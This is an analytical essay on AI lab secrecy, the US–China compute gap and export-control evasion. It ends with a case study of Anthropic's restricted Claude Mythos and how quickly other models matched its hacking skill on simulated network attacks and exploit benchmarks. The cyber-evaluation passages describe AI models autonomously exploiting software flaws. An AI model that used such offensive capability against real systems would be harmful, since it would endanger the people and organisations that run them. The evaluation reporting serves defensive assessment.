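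| Developers' heads | The central idea, and judgment about what to do when training goes wrong | Fewer people who know the whole recipe, vetting, clear rules on what staff may discuss outside | Whatever they know when they leave |

Security measures for code and documents would barely protect the central idea, which was to reward only the final answers. They would better protect details such as the limit on the clip function, which few people would bother to memorize. The laboratory would also have to restrict its own AI tools, because a coding assistant with access to everything could reveal one team's work to someone on another team who isn't allowed to see it.

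RAND's main protection for what people know is compartmentalization, which means giving each employee only the parts that their work requires. A simple model shows why. If *n* people know a secret, and each has a chance *p* of letting it out in a given year, independently of the others, then

chance that the secret lasts a year = (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose that *p*, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, is 1 in 1,000. With 2,000 people the secret has a 14 per cent chance of lasting the year, and with 50 people it has a 95 per cent chance. Over five years the chance with 50 people falls to 78 per cent. This value of *p* is invented, and a foreign intelligence service would raise it for the people who know most. Los Alamos also restricted information, but the spies Fuchs and Hall were among the few with access to the design.

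### The case for state-grade secrecy

*Situational Awareness* argues that AI laboratories should aim for the top of this scale. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between teams. Google DeepMind, part of the company that employed Ding, may have had the best security of any laboratory, yet it rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

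In his view, protecting methods is more urgent than protecting weights. A thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have gained a model that was soon out of date, but the laboratories were already developing the methods for much stronger future models. He pointed out that the United States was restricting chip exports, which might triple the cost of computing for Chinese companies, while letting methods of about equal value leak.

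He proposed two stages. Laboratories would first adopt the habits of secretive trading firms, which he thought would be enough against ordinary industrial espionage. As Chinese espionage grew, the government would help the laboratories adopt much stricter measures. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms built for classified material, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to change jobs. No one could run code without another person's approval, the data centers would have no connection to outside networks, and the National Security Agency would keep testing the defenses. He reported one security expert's estimate that even a crash effort by a private company would probably fail to protect the weights if China made stealing them its top priority.

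Aschenbrenner also expected American laboratories to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. He thought that without those breakthroughs, Chinese developers would run out of useful training data and get stuck. No public case shows the theft of such a method, though a successful theft might have stayed hidden. R1 counts against the second prediction, because DeepSeek built this reasoning model largely with published ideas and its own research.

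### What the secrecy would cost

Critics of strict security usually complain that it slows research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that stronger measures hamper collaboration and delay development. Aschenbrenner replies that a 10 per cent slowdown may hurt one company against its competitors, but that the country gains if every laboratory accepts it. He argues that it is better to make progress at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than to go faster and lose everything to theft. He adds that the government will eventually demand strict security, and that a sudden change would disrupt research more than a gradual one.

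His own estimate of algorithmic progress, half an order of magnitude a year, makes it possible to test this. If a laboratory works at a fraction *s* of full speed and its methods stay exclusive for *t* years, they give it an advantage in effective compute of

10^(0.5 × *s* × *t*).

The advantage is a factor of 1.8 at full speed if methods leak after six months. If methods stay exclusive for two years, it is 7.9 at 90 per cent of full speed and 3.2 at half speed. So Aschenbrenner is right that a modest slowdown matters little if the secrecy works.

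The laboratory's advantage depends heavily on *t*, the time before competitors have its methods, which it only partly controls. Security can delay theft and leaks by employees, but it can't stop others from making the same discovery. If competitors rediscover the methods after eight months, a laboratory working at 90 per cent of full speed has an advantage of only 2.0, hardly more than it had without the extra security. Against a rival that does all its own research, the slowdown only sets the laboratory back, by a factor of about 1.12 a year, or 1.6 over four years.

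The AI cases so far suggest that rediscovery is often quick. EleutherAI found part of the Chinchilla result by accident, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Aschenbrenner could reply that these cases date from a time when most of the groundwork was public. As the leading laboratories publish less, outsiders have less to build on and may take longer to find each new method. That is plausible, but the public evidence can't settle it, because outsiders don't hear about the methods that stay secret.

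Laboratories that vetted staff strictly would also lose some researchers. American security clearances normally require citizenship, which Ding did not have. A citizenship rule would exclude people like him, but also many honest researchers from China and elsewhere, some of whom would take their skills to a competitor, as Qian did. Others, citizens included, would refuse to work under constant monitoring when a university or another company offered more freedom. The formula above includes this loss only if *s* covers the people who leave or never apply, so a laboratory could easily underestimate the slowdown. Aschenbrenner's plan would reduce the problem by starting with the few dozen people who need the details of a given breakthrough. But a researcher who sees only one part of the work is less likely to notice how it relates to another.

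Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. DeepSeek had to answer referees' questions about R1 because it submitted its method to a journal. Historians still argue about whether the bomb designed in the Nth Country Experiment would have worked, because the records are censored. A laboratory could let vetted outsiders inspect its methods confidentially, but there would be few of them, and the public would have to trust them.

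On safety, Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy gives the leading country time. He argues that a country could slow down to make a dangerous system safe if it were one or two years ahead, but not if it were only one or two months ahead. This assumes that the leader would use the time for safety, and that guarding methods can produce a lead that long. Such a lead would require methods to stay exclusive for far longer than OpenAI's did with o1.

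Because of these costs, strict protection makes most sense for methods that few people need to know, that outsiders can't infer from the product, and that competitors are unlikely to find soon. Laboratories will find the last condition hardest to judge, since a competitor may be keeping the same discovery secret. The case for strong security is clearer for weights, because no competitor can rediscover them and few employees need direct access to them. RAND advises any company that may one day need level 4 or 5 to plan its buildings, vetting and supplier checks now, because these can take years to put in place.

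## China's shortage of chips and its lag of months

Guarding methods is worthwhile only if competitors lack methods more than they lack chips and money. China is the best test of this. Its AI companies employ skilled researchers, read what American companies publish and learn from the outputs of American models, but American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Their best models trail the American ones by only about half a year, a much smaller gap than we would expect if compute decided who leads.

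### The gap in chips and money

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, they divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. This measure ignores memory and software. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the practical performance of chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, because Huawei's software is less mature.

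Estimates of the American advantage depend heavily on what the analyst compares. The table draws on 80,000 Hours, three Epoch AI publications (including *Geopolitics of AI*), and *Why America Wins*, an essay by AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The investment figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, as summarized by The Next Web (2026).

| Comparison | American advantage | Source |
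|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute in 2025: Anthropic against MiniMax and Z.AI together | Over 10 times | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power of each country, December 2026 | About 16 times | 80,000 Hours |
| Where the world's AI compute has ended up since 2022: 72 per cent against about 10 | About 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Advanced AI chips in 2024: 75 per cent against 15 | 5 times | AI Futures Project |
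| Compute in new chips, 2026: Nvidia against Huawei | About 25 times | Epoch AI |
| Private investment in AI: $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion | 23 times | The Next Web |
| AI revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic against China's six leading AI companies | About 10 times | Epoch AI |

The two recent estimates for whole countries, 16 and 7, are hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours doesn't show how it arrived at 16. Epoch AI's figure of 7 comes from customs records and includes the chips China makes itself, so outsiders can check it more easily.

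The gap in compute between countries also differs from the gap between individual AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent.

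Chinese companies have less money as well as fewer chips. AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did, and estimates that export controls make their compute about 60 per cent more expensive. Together, these figures imply that American companies added about 6.4 times as much new compute as Chinese companies.

The shortage may have been partly due to Chinese companies choosing not to spend more. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from about the end of 2024, the historian Chris Miller noted that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which is odd if chips were scarce. Apart from ByteDance, the large Chinese technology companies hadn't steadily raised their spending on data centers. Miller suggested they doubted there was a market,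 feared what a chatbot might say about Xi Jinping, and were still cautious after the government's crackdown on their industry in 2019 and 2020.

### How analysts measure the lag

Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. The index assumes that a model's score on a test is roughly

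score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model needn't take every test, and a high score on an easy test doesn't lift it far.

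The measured lag depends on when models are released, and it can double in a few months just because nobody in China has released a stronger one. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the index, just above the 144.0 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out four months earlier. When DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 that December, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than eight months old and Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0.

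The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives an average lag of four months for open-weight models if catching up means being statistically hard to tell apart from the earlier leader, and six months if it means having an estimated score at least as high.

The choice of test can matter even more. Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its scores on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks older, on 30 of them. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that none of the 35 tested cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics. Scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on a popular index by the company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on preliminary results from Epoch AI's index. Programming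 and work as an agent make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and developers can improve these skills quickly with reinforcement learning.

Stanford's AI Index reports a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and ByteDance's had 1,464. On the usual scale for such contests, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the higher-scoring model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap isn't meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes.

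As with o1, release dates understate the lag. Anthropic finished training Mythos about three months before it released a preview, according to the newsletter Noahpinion.

### From chips to months

A simple model shows why so large a gap in chips can produce so small a gap in time. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on effective compute. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. The follower's grows just as fast but is always *r* times smaller. The follower therefore reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of *r*, and it trails by

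lag in years = ln *r* / ln *g*.

The factor *g* is the yearly growth in compute multiplied by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a factor of 2.83 a year. Rounding these up to 5 and 3 gives *g* = 15. The table also includes algorithmic progress of ten times a year, because Epoch AI considers that rate or a higher one possible, though it calls the existing estimates very uncertain.

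| Yearly growth: compute × algorithms | Lag with 7 times less compute | With 10 times less | With 16 times less | With 10 times less, if copying saves a factor of 3 | Extra lag if methods are half a year old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 × 2.83 | 9.5 months | 11.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 × 3 | 8.6 months | 10.2 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 × 10 | 6.0 months | 7.1 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a tenfold shortage equals ten months of growth, and doubling the shortage adds only three months. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers expect China to be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, which is close to the lag a sixteenfold shortage would cause at that growth rate.

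The calculation also separates the effect of methods from that of chips. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods that are six months old trails by 12.6 months. Learning all the leader's methods immediately would shorten the lag by 2.4 months, and getting as many chips as the leader would shorten it by 10.2. Chips therefore account for about four fifths of the lag, which counts against the bottleneck claim. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, methods account for a third of the lag, and keeping them secret matters more.

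How much remains to be explained depends on the inputs. If the gap is sixteenfold and algorithms improve threefold a year, something else must have shortened the lag by nearly six months. If the gap is sevenfold and algorithms improve tenfold a year, the formula gives the observed lag without any copying.

The model assumes that both sides grow at the same rate and that equal effective compute gives equal capability. But companies can waste compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, nearly ninety times what DeepSeek used for R1, yet R1 scored slightly higher on the capabilities index. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, and R1 also benefited from the unusually large gain from reasoning.

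The calculation also assumes that both countries divide their chips among companies in a similar way. AI Futures Project imagines a case in which China puts two thirds of its chips, or 10 per cent of the world's supply, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. The American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese project, and the formula gives a lag of two to three months. On this basis, the group forecasts a lag of three to six months through 2028. It expected China to start concentrating its chips in 2026, but in October 2026 Epoch AI still described six leading Chinese AI companies with separate businesses.

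### Better designs and copied methods

Chinese companies have good reason to save compute. Epoch AI notes that a company with small training runs can take more risks on new designs, because it loses far less than a company with huge runs if a design fails. But a new design closes the gap with American companies only if it helps Chinese companies more. Once DeepSeek publishes a method, American companies can use it too, and a tenfold gap in compute would still be tenfold. Some innovations even save more compute in larger training runs, and Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example.

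Finding new methods takes chips as well. The 2025 paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* distinguishes the total operations an experiment uses from the hardware it needs at one time. A better way of splitting a model across chips may take few operations to develop, but testing it requires many chips. The paper concludes that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress.

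More researchers wouldn't easily make up for China's shortage of chips. AI Futures Project modeled a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers, in the form of AI systems, and found that progress sped up only 25 times because the new researchers had to share the same chips for their experiments. China isn't clearly gaining researchers either. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 still worked at one in 2025. She also doubts that electricity helps China much. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and cheap power can't replace chips and memory.

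Leaders also benefit from copying, since they learn from followers' papers and staff. Economists who study innovation think such spillovers matter a great deal, but Epoch AI doubts that even these economists would expect spillovers to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several times. 80,000 Hours cites a higher estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes about half of the gap between Chinese and American models, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. This fits the formula, because four times the chips would reduce a sixteenfold shortage to a fourfold one, which halves the lag at any growth rate. But distillation would then explain the whole difference between the actual lag and the 13 months expected from compute alone. If better designs or rented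 chips also shortened the lag, either distillation contributes less or the lag from compute alone is longer than 13 months. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation didn't fully explain the progress of Chinese companies, and that export controls and limited capital held them back.

### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In the ChinaTalk interview, Lennart Heim of RAND says the first rules were flawed. Nvidia designed a chip, the H800, that complied with the rules but was about as useful for AI as the banned chips. The government didn't restrict it until October 2023. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 older Nvidia chips before the rules tightened. In December 2024 the government extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, the very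 fast memory that AI chips need.

Heim thinks the controls take years to have their full effect. A company that needs 20,000 chips for a training run can use old stock, but not once a run needs hundreds of thousands or millions. A company with fewer chips can also serve fewer customers, so it earns less money to buy more chips. R1 came out little more than a year after the rules were tightened, which was too early to show whether they would work.

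Chinese companies get American technology in several ways.

- **Legal purchases.** Epoch AI counts about a million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China in 2024. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the more powerful H200, but Beijing told its companies to hold off, to protect the Chinese chip industry. According to 80,000 Hours, they instead bought more than a million graphics cards for gaming and design, which fall just under the export limits.
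- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China. One group replaced the Nvidia labels on its chips with those of an invented brand.
- **Parts.** Huawei obtained about three million pieces of processor silicon through a proxy from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).
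- **Renting.** The controls don't stop a Chinese company from using chips in a foreign data center. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

Renting makes every estimate of the gap doubtful. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. If Chinese companies rented another 5 per cent of the world's compute in countries such as Malaysia, the gap in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate would shrink from 7.2 times to 4.8, and the calculated lag at *g* = 15 would fall from 8.7 months to 7.0. The 5 per cent is invented, but the example shows that rented chips could explain much of what people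 attribute to distillation.

By the same formula, if the median estimate is right, losing all its smuggled chips would cut China's compute by a third but set it back by only about 1.8 months. Still, enforcement can work. After American threats, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Loosening the rules could also have a large effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

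Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies and supports the controls, argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes and stopping distillation. It cites a study in which stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times China's compute. At *g* = 15, that produces a lag of 10.6 months. A 12-month lead would require 15 times China's compute and a 24-month lead 225 times, so reaching 24 months would take something besides chips. Anthropic expects AI models to do more and more of the research, which would let the side with more compute also improve its algorithms faster. The two sides would then grow at different rates, and the formula would understate the lag.

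### Is the lag growing?

In spring 2025 RAND's commentary predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its advantage in chips. The prediction about models was wrong, at least by Epoch AI's index, on which DeepSeek's V3.2 was about nine points behind Gemini 3 Pro in December.

There were more signs in 2026 that the gap was narrowing. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous twelve months. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the time open-weight models take to catch up with the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation. But the leader has usually moved on to the next generation by then, so a follower can copy each new kind of model sooner without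 getting closer to the best one.

Other evaluators see the gap widening. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older, and said the gap was growing. Mathematics was the exception. The Decoder, which reported the results, cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Tang Jie, a Chinese executive at Z.AI, has also said that the gap may be widening. He has less reason than CAISI to exaggerate China's weakness, though he may want more state support.

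Epoch AI's index shows no clear trend in the lag. Kimi K3's lag of about five months was shorter than the seven-month average since 2023, and the latest figure from 80,000 Hours is between the two. scaling01 calculated that China would take about 11 months from April 2026 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview if the national trend continued. Moonshot and Z.AI would match it around the end of December if their own faster trends continued.

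A widening gap in chips would take time to show up in the lag. American companies are building data centers faster than Chinese companies can, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. But even if the overall gap doubled from tenfold to twentyfold, by the formula the lag would grow by only three months, less than the normal variation between releases. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and is less sure about the longer run.

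### The machines that print the chips

China would not need American chips if it could make enough good ones itself. Chip factories print circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can draw finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019.

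Without EUV, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter with its best process, compared with TSMC's 224 million. The newest Huawei AI chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Chinese factories are also making only enough high-bandwidth memory this year for about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips, and Huawei relies on stockpiles, smuggling and slower memory for the rest. If Huawei had to use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

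China has known for years that EUV lithography works. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and thieves have taken trade secrets from ASML. That knowledge, the money and the stolen documents have not yet been enough for China to make its own production EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype, but a prototype is far from a machine that a factory can rely on every day. In September 2026 Epoch AI still thought Chinese-made EUV machines were unlikely before 2030.

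Heim's explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that technicians learn from experienced colleagues and many test runs. A thief who takes ASML's blueprints still lacks it. He suspects that tacit knowledge matters less in AI because the field is much younger. AI developers can also learn more easily from a finished product. DeepSeek could study how o1 behaved and test its own ideas on chips it already had, but nobody can work out how to build a lithography machine by examining the chips it prints.

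Chinese AI companies mostly know how to train strong models but lack the chips, largely because the skill of making EUV machines hasn't spread. The claim that knowledge is the bottleneck is therefore weak for language models and much stronger for the machines that make their chips, though export controls on components probably account for some of the delay as well. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and parts.

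## Claude Mythos and other models held back from the public, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Most competitors learned what the model could do but could not use it, study it or distill it (train their own models on its answers). Their progress over the next few months therefore gives some idea of how an announcement affects competitors when most of them cannot distill the model.

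### What Anthropic disclosed and what it withheld

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human guidance, it found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

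Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use. The partners included at least one direct competitor, Google, which could use the model only for defense.

Anthropic withheld the weights, the training method and the details of unfixed flaws. But it said that the model's hacking skills came from its general ability to write code and reason. Competitors could conclude from this that they needed no special technique and could expect the same skills if they kept improving their models at programming.

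Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many of the unfixed flaws. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from it. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash, which proves that Anthropic had the description in April. The announcement similarly established that the model existed without revealing its contents.

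The restrictions changed several times. On 9 June, according to the website mythos.one, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and passed risky questions about hacking or biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Claude Mythos 5 remained restricted. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that later in June the American government limited both models to citizens and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. In October Anthropic opened a program through which security professionals can apply for three levels of access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI also makes organizations register before they can use its most capable models for security work.

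### Who matched Mythos, and on which test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. One test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

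On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) said that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Anthropic's own team had reportedly estimated that competitors would need 6 to 18 months to catch up, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly*. In AISI's next report, in May, GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

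The table lists the main comparisons since then. Scores in the Mythos column are for Mythos Preview unless another version is listed. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, CyberGym measures how well it finds flaws, and CTF Archive is a set of hacking puzzles.

| Published | Model | Test | Result | Mythos | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Network attack | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Axios, citing AISI |
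| May | GPT-5.5 | Network attack | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) | AISI |
| 8 July | GPT-5.5 | CTF Archive | 70.5% | 65.6% | CAISI |
| 8 July | GPT-5.5 | ExploitBench | 40.7% | 57.2% | CAISI |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Network attack | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | AISI and CAISI |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitBench | 76.5% | 57.2% (measured by CAISI) | Z.ai |
| August | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 57.2% (measured by CAISI) | Z.ai |
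| August | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5 or Fable 5) | Z.ai |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models with similar success rates. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of sets of ten attempts, so 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 are practically the same result. The improvement in Mythos Preview itself is more likely to be real, because a model with a 30 per cent success rate would succeed six or more times in only about 5 per cent of sets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had done before.

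GPT-5.5 matched the early April version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had already improved the model by then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested both models in the same way and put GPT-5.5 five points ahead on puzzles and more than 16 points behind on ExploitBench. If Z.ai's table is right, OpenAI's next model passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench too, within about four months of the announcement. That is still less than the shortest time Anthropic's team reportedly expected.

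By the summer, completing the network attack was no longer rare. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models on public sale had done it, and that the two best models succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The assessment doesn't name the four, and some may be Anthropic's.

### The open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can refuse customers, watch for misuse or withdraw the model, but none of this is possible once people have downloaded a model's weights. AISI therefore also measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking, which gives defenders an idea of how long they have to prepare.

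In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI also tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it. Its lag on that test must have been longer than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

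The open-weight models were also cheap to run. According to AISI, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. People can use such models without having the knowledge or money that went into developing them.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. With a lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November, and two candidates had appeared by August.

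Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and promised the weights by the end of the month. The model finished the network attack in one of ten attempts, but on average it reached step 17, just above Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview's 22. The average is the better guide because it draws on all ten attempts, and by that measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The most capable models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws.

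The stronger claim came from Z.ai in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, against 83.8 for Anthropic's model and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead over Anthropic amounts to about ten tasks out of 1,507, with one try at each, so it could easily be luck. Z.ai's table lists the Anthropic model as Fable 5, with risky questions passed to Opus 4.8, but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* calls it Mythos 5. If the table is right, Mythos 5, the restricted model, might have scored higher.

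No independent party had confirmed the score when Z.ai published it. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post, reported on 18 August that the model was missing from the ranking kept by CyberGym's maintainers. It also said that scores depend heavily on how much information the test gives about each flaw. One older model solved 3 per cent of the tasks when given the least information and 17 per cent when given the most. Z.ai did not state in its notes which version of the test it used.

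ExploitBench gives a more useful comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, far behind the 78.0 of Anthropic's newer model but close to the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai again reported the GLM-5.3 score itself, but its scores for two other models are close to CAISI's (40.0 against 38.1 for Opus 4.8, and 32.2 against 32 for Kimi K3), so the two sets of results seem roughly comparable. If the GLM-5.3 score holds up, an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview on this test in a little over four months.

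Z.ai also held its model back, publishing the scores first and withholding the weights for two weeks while security partners examined them. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available.

### Copying, or the same path

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on the network attack 23 days after Mythos Preview was announced, too soon for the announcement to explain the result. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that knew all the methods would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and OpenAI didn't know them. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) mentions an accidental leak on 26 March, but even that would have given OpenAI only 35 days. OpenAI must have trained most of GPT-5.5 before it knew what Anthropic had.

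The announcement could still have affected a company's last few weeks of work on a model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart, and the second had twice as many successes, so a late round of training can matter a lot. But this would help only a company that already had a nearly finished model of similar strength.

AISI's records suggest why two companies reached similar capabilities at about the same time. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the longest tasks a company 23 days behind could handle would be only about 11 per cent shorter, a difference most tests couldn't detect. Both models then exceeded that trend, which suggests the two companies had improved them in similar ways.

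Z.ai had more time, so the question is more open for GLM-5.3. Its models' scores on CyberGym had already been rising steeply, from 23.5 per cent for GLM-4.7 to 43.2 for GLM-5, which it described in February, and 68.7 for GLM-5.1. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.2 then reached 77.2. GLM-5.3's gain of seven more points in August looks like the next step in a series that began before Mythos was publicly known. Z.ai also says that it used the same base model as before and that hacking skills grew faster than it expected as it did more post-training. This agrees with Anthropic's account of where Mythos Preview's skills came from. If models learn to hack as they get better at programming, every company that works on programming will develop models with these skills, whatever its competitors announce.

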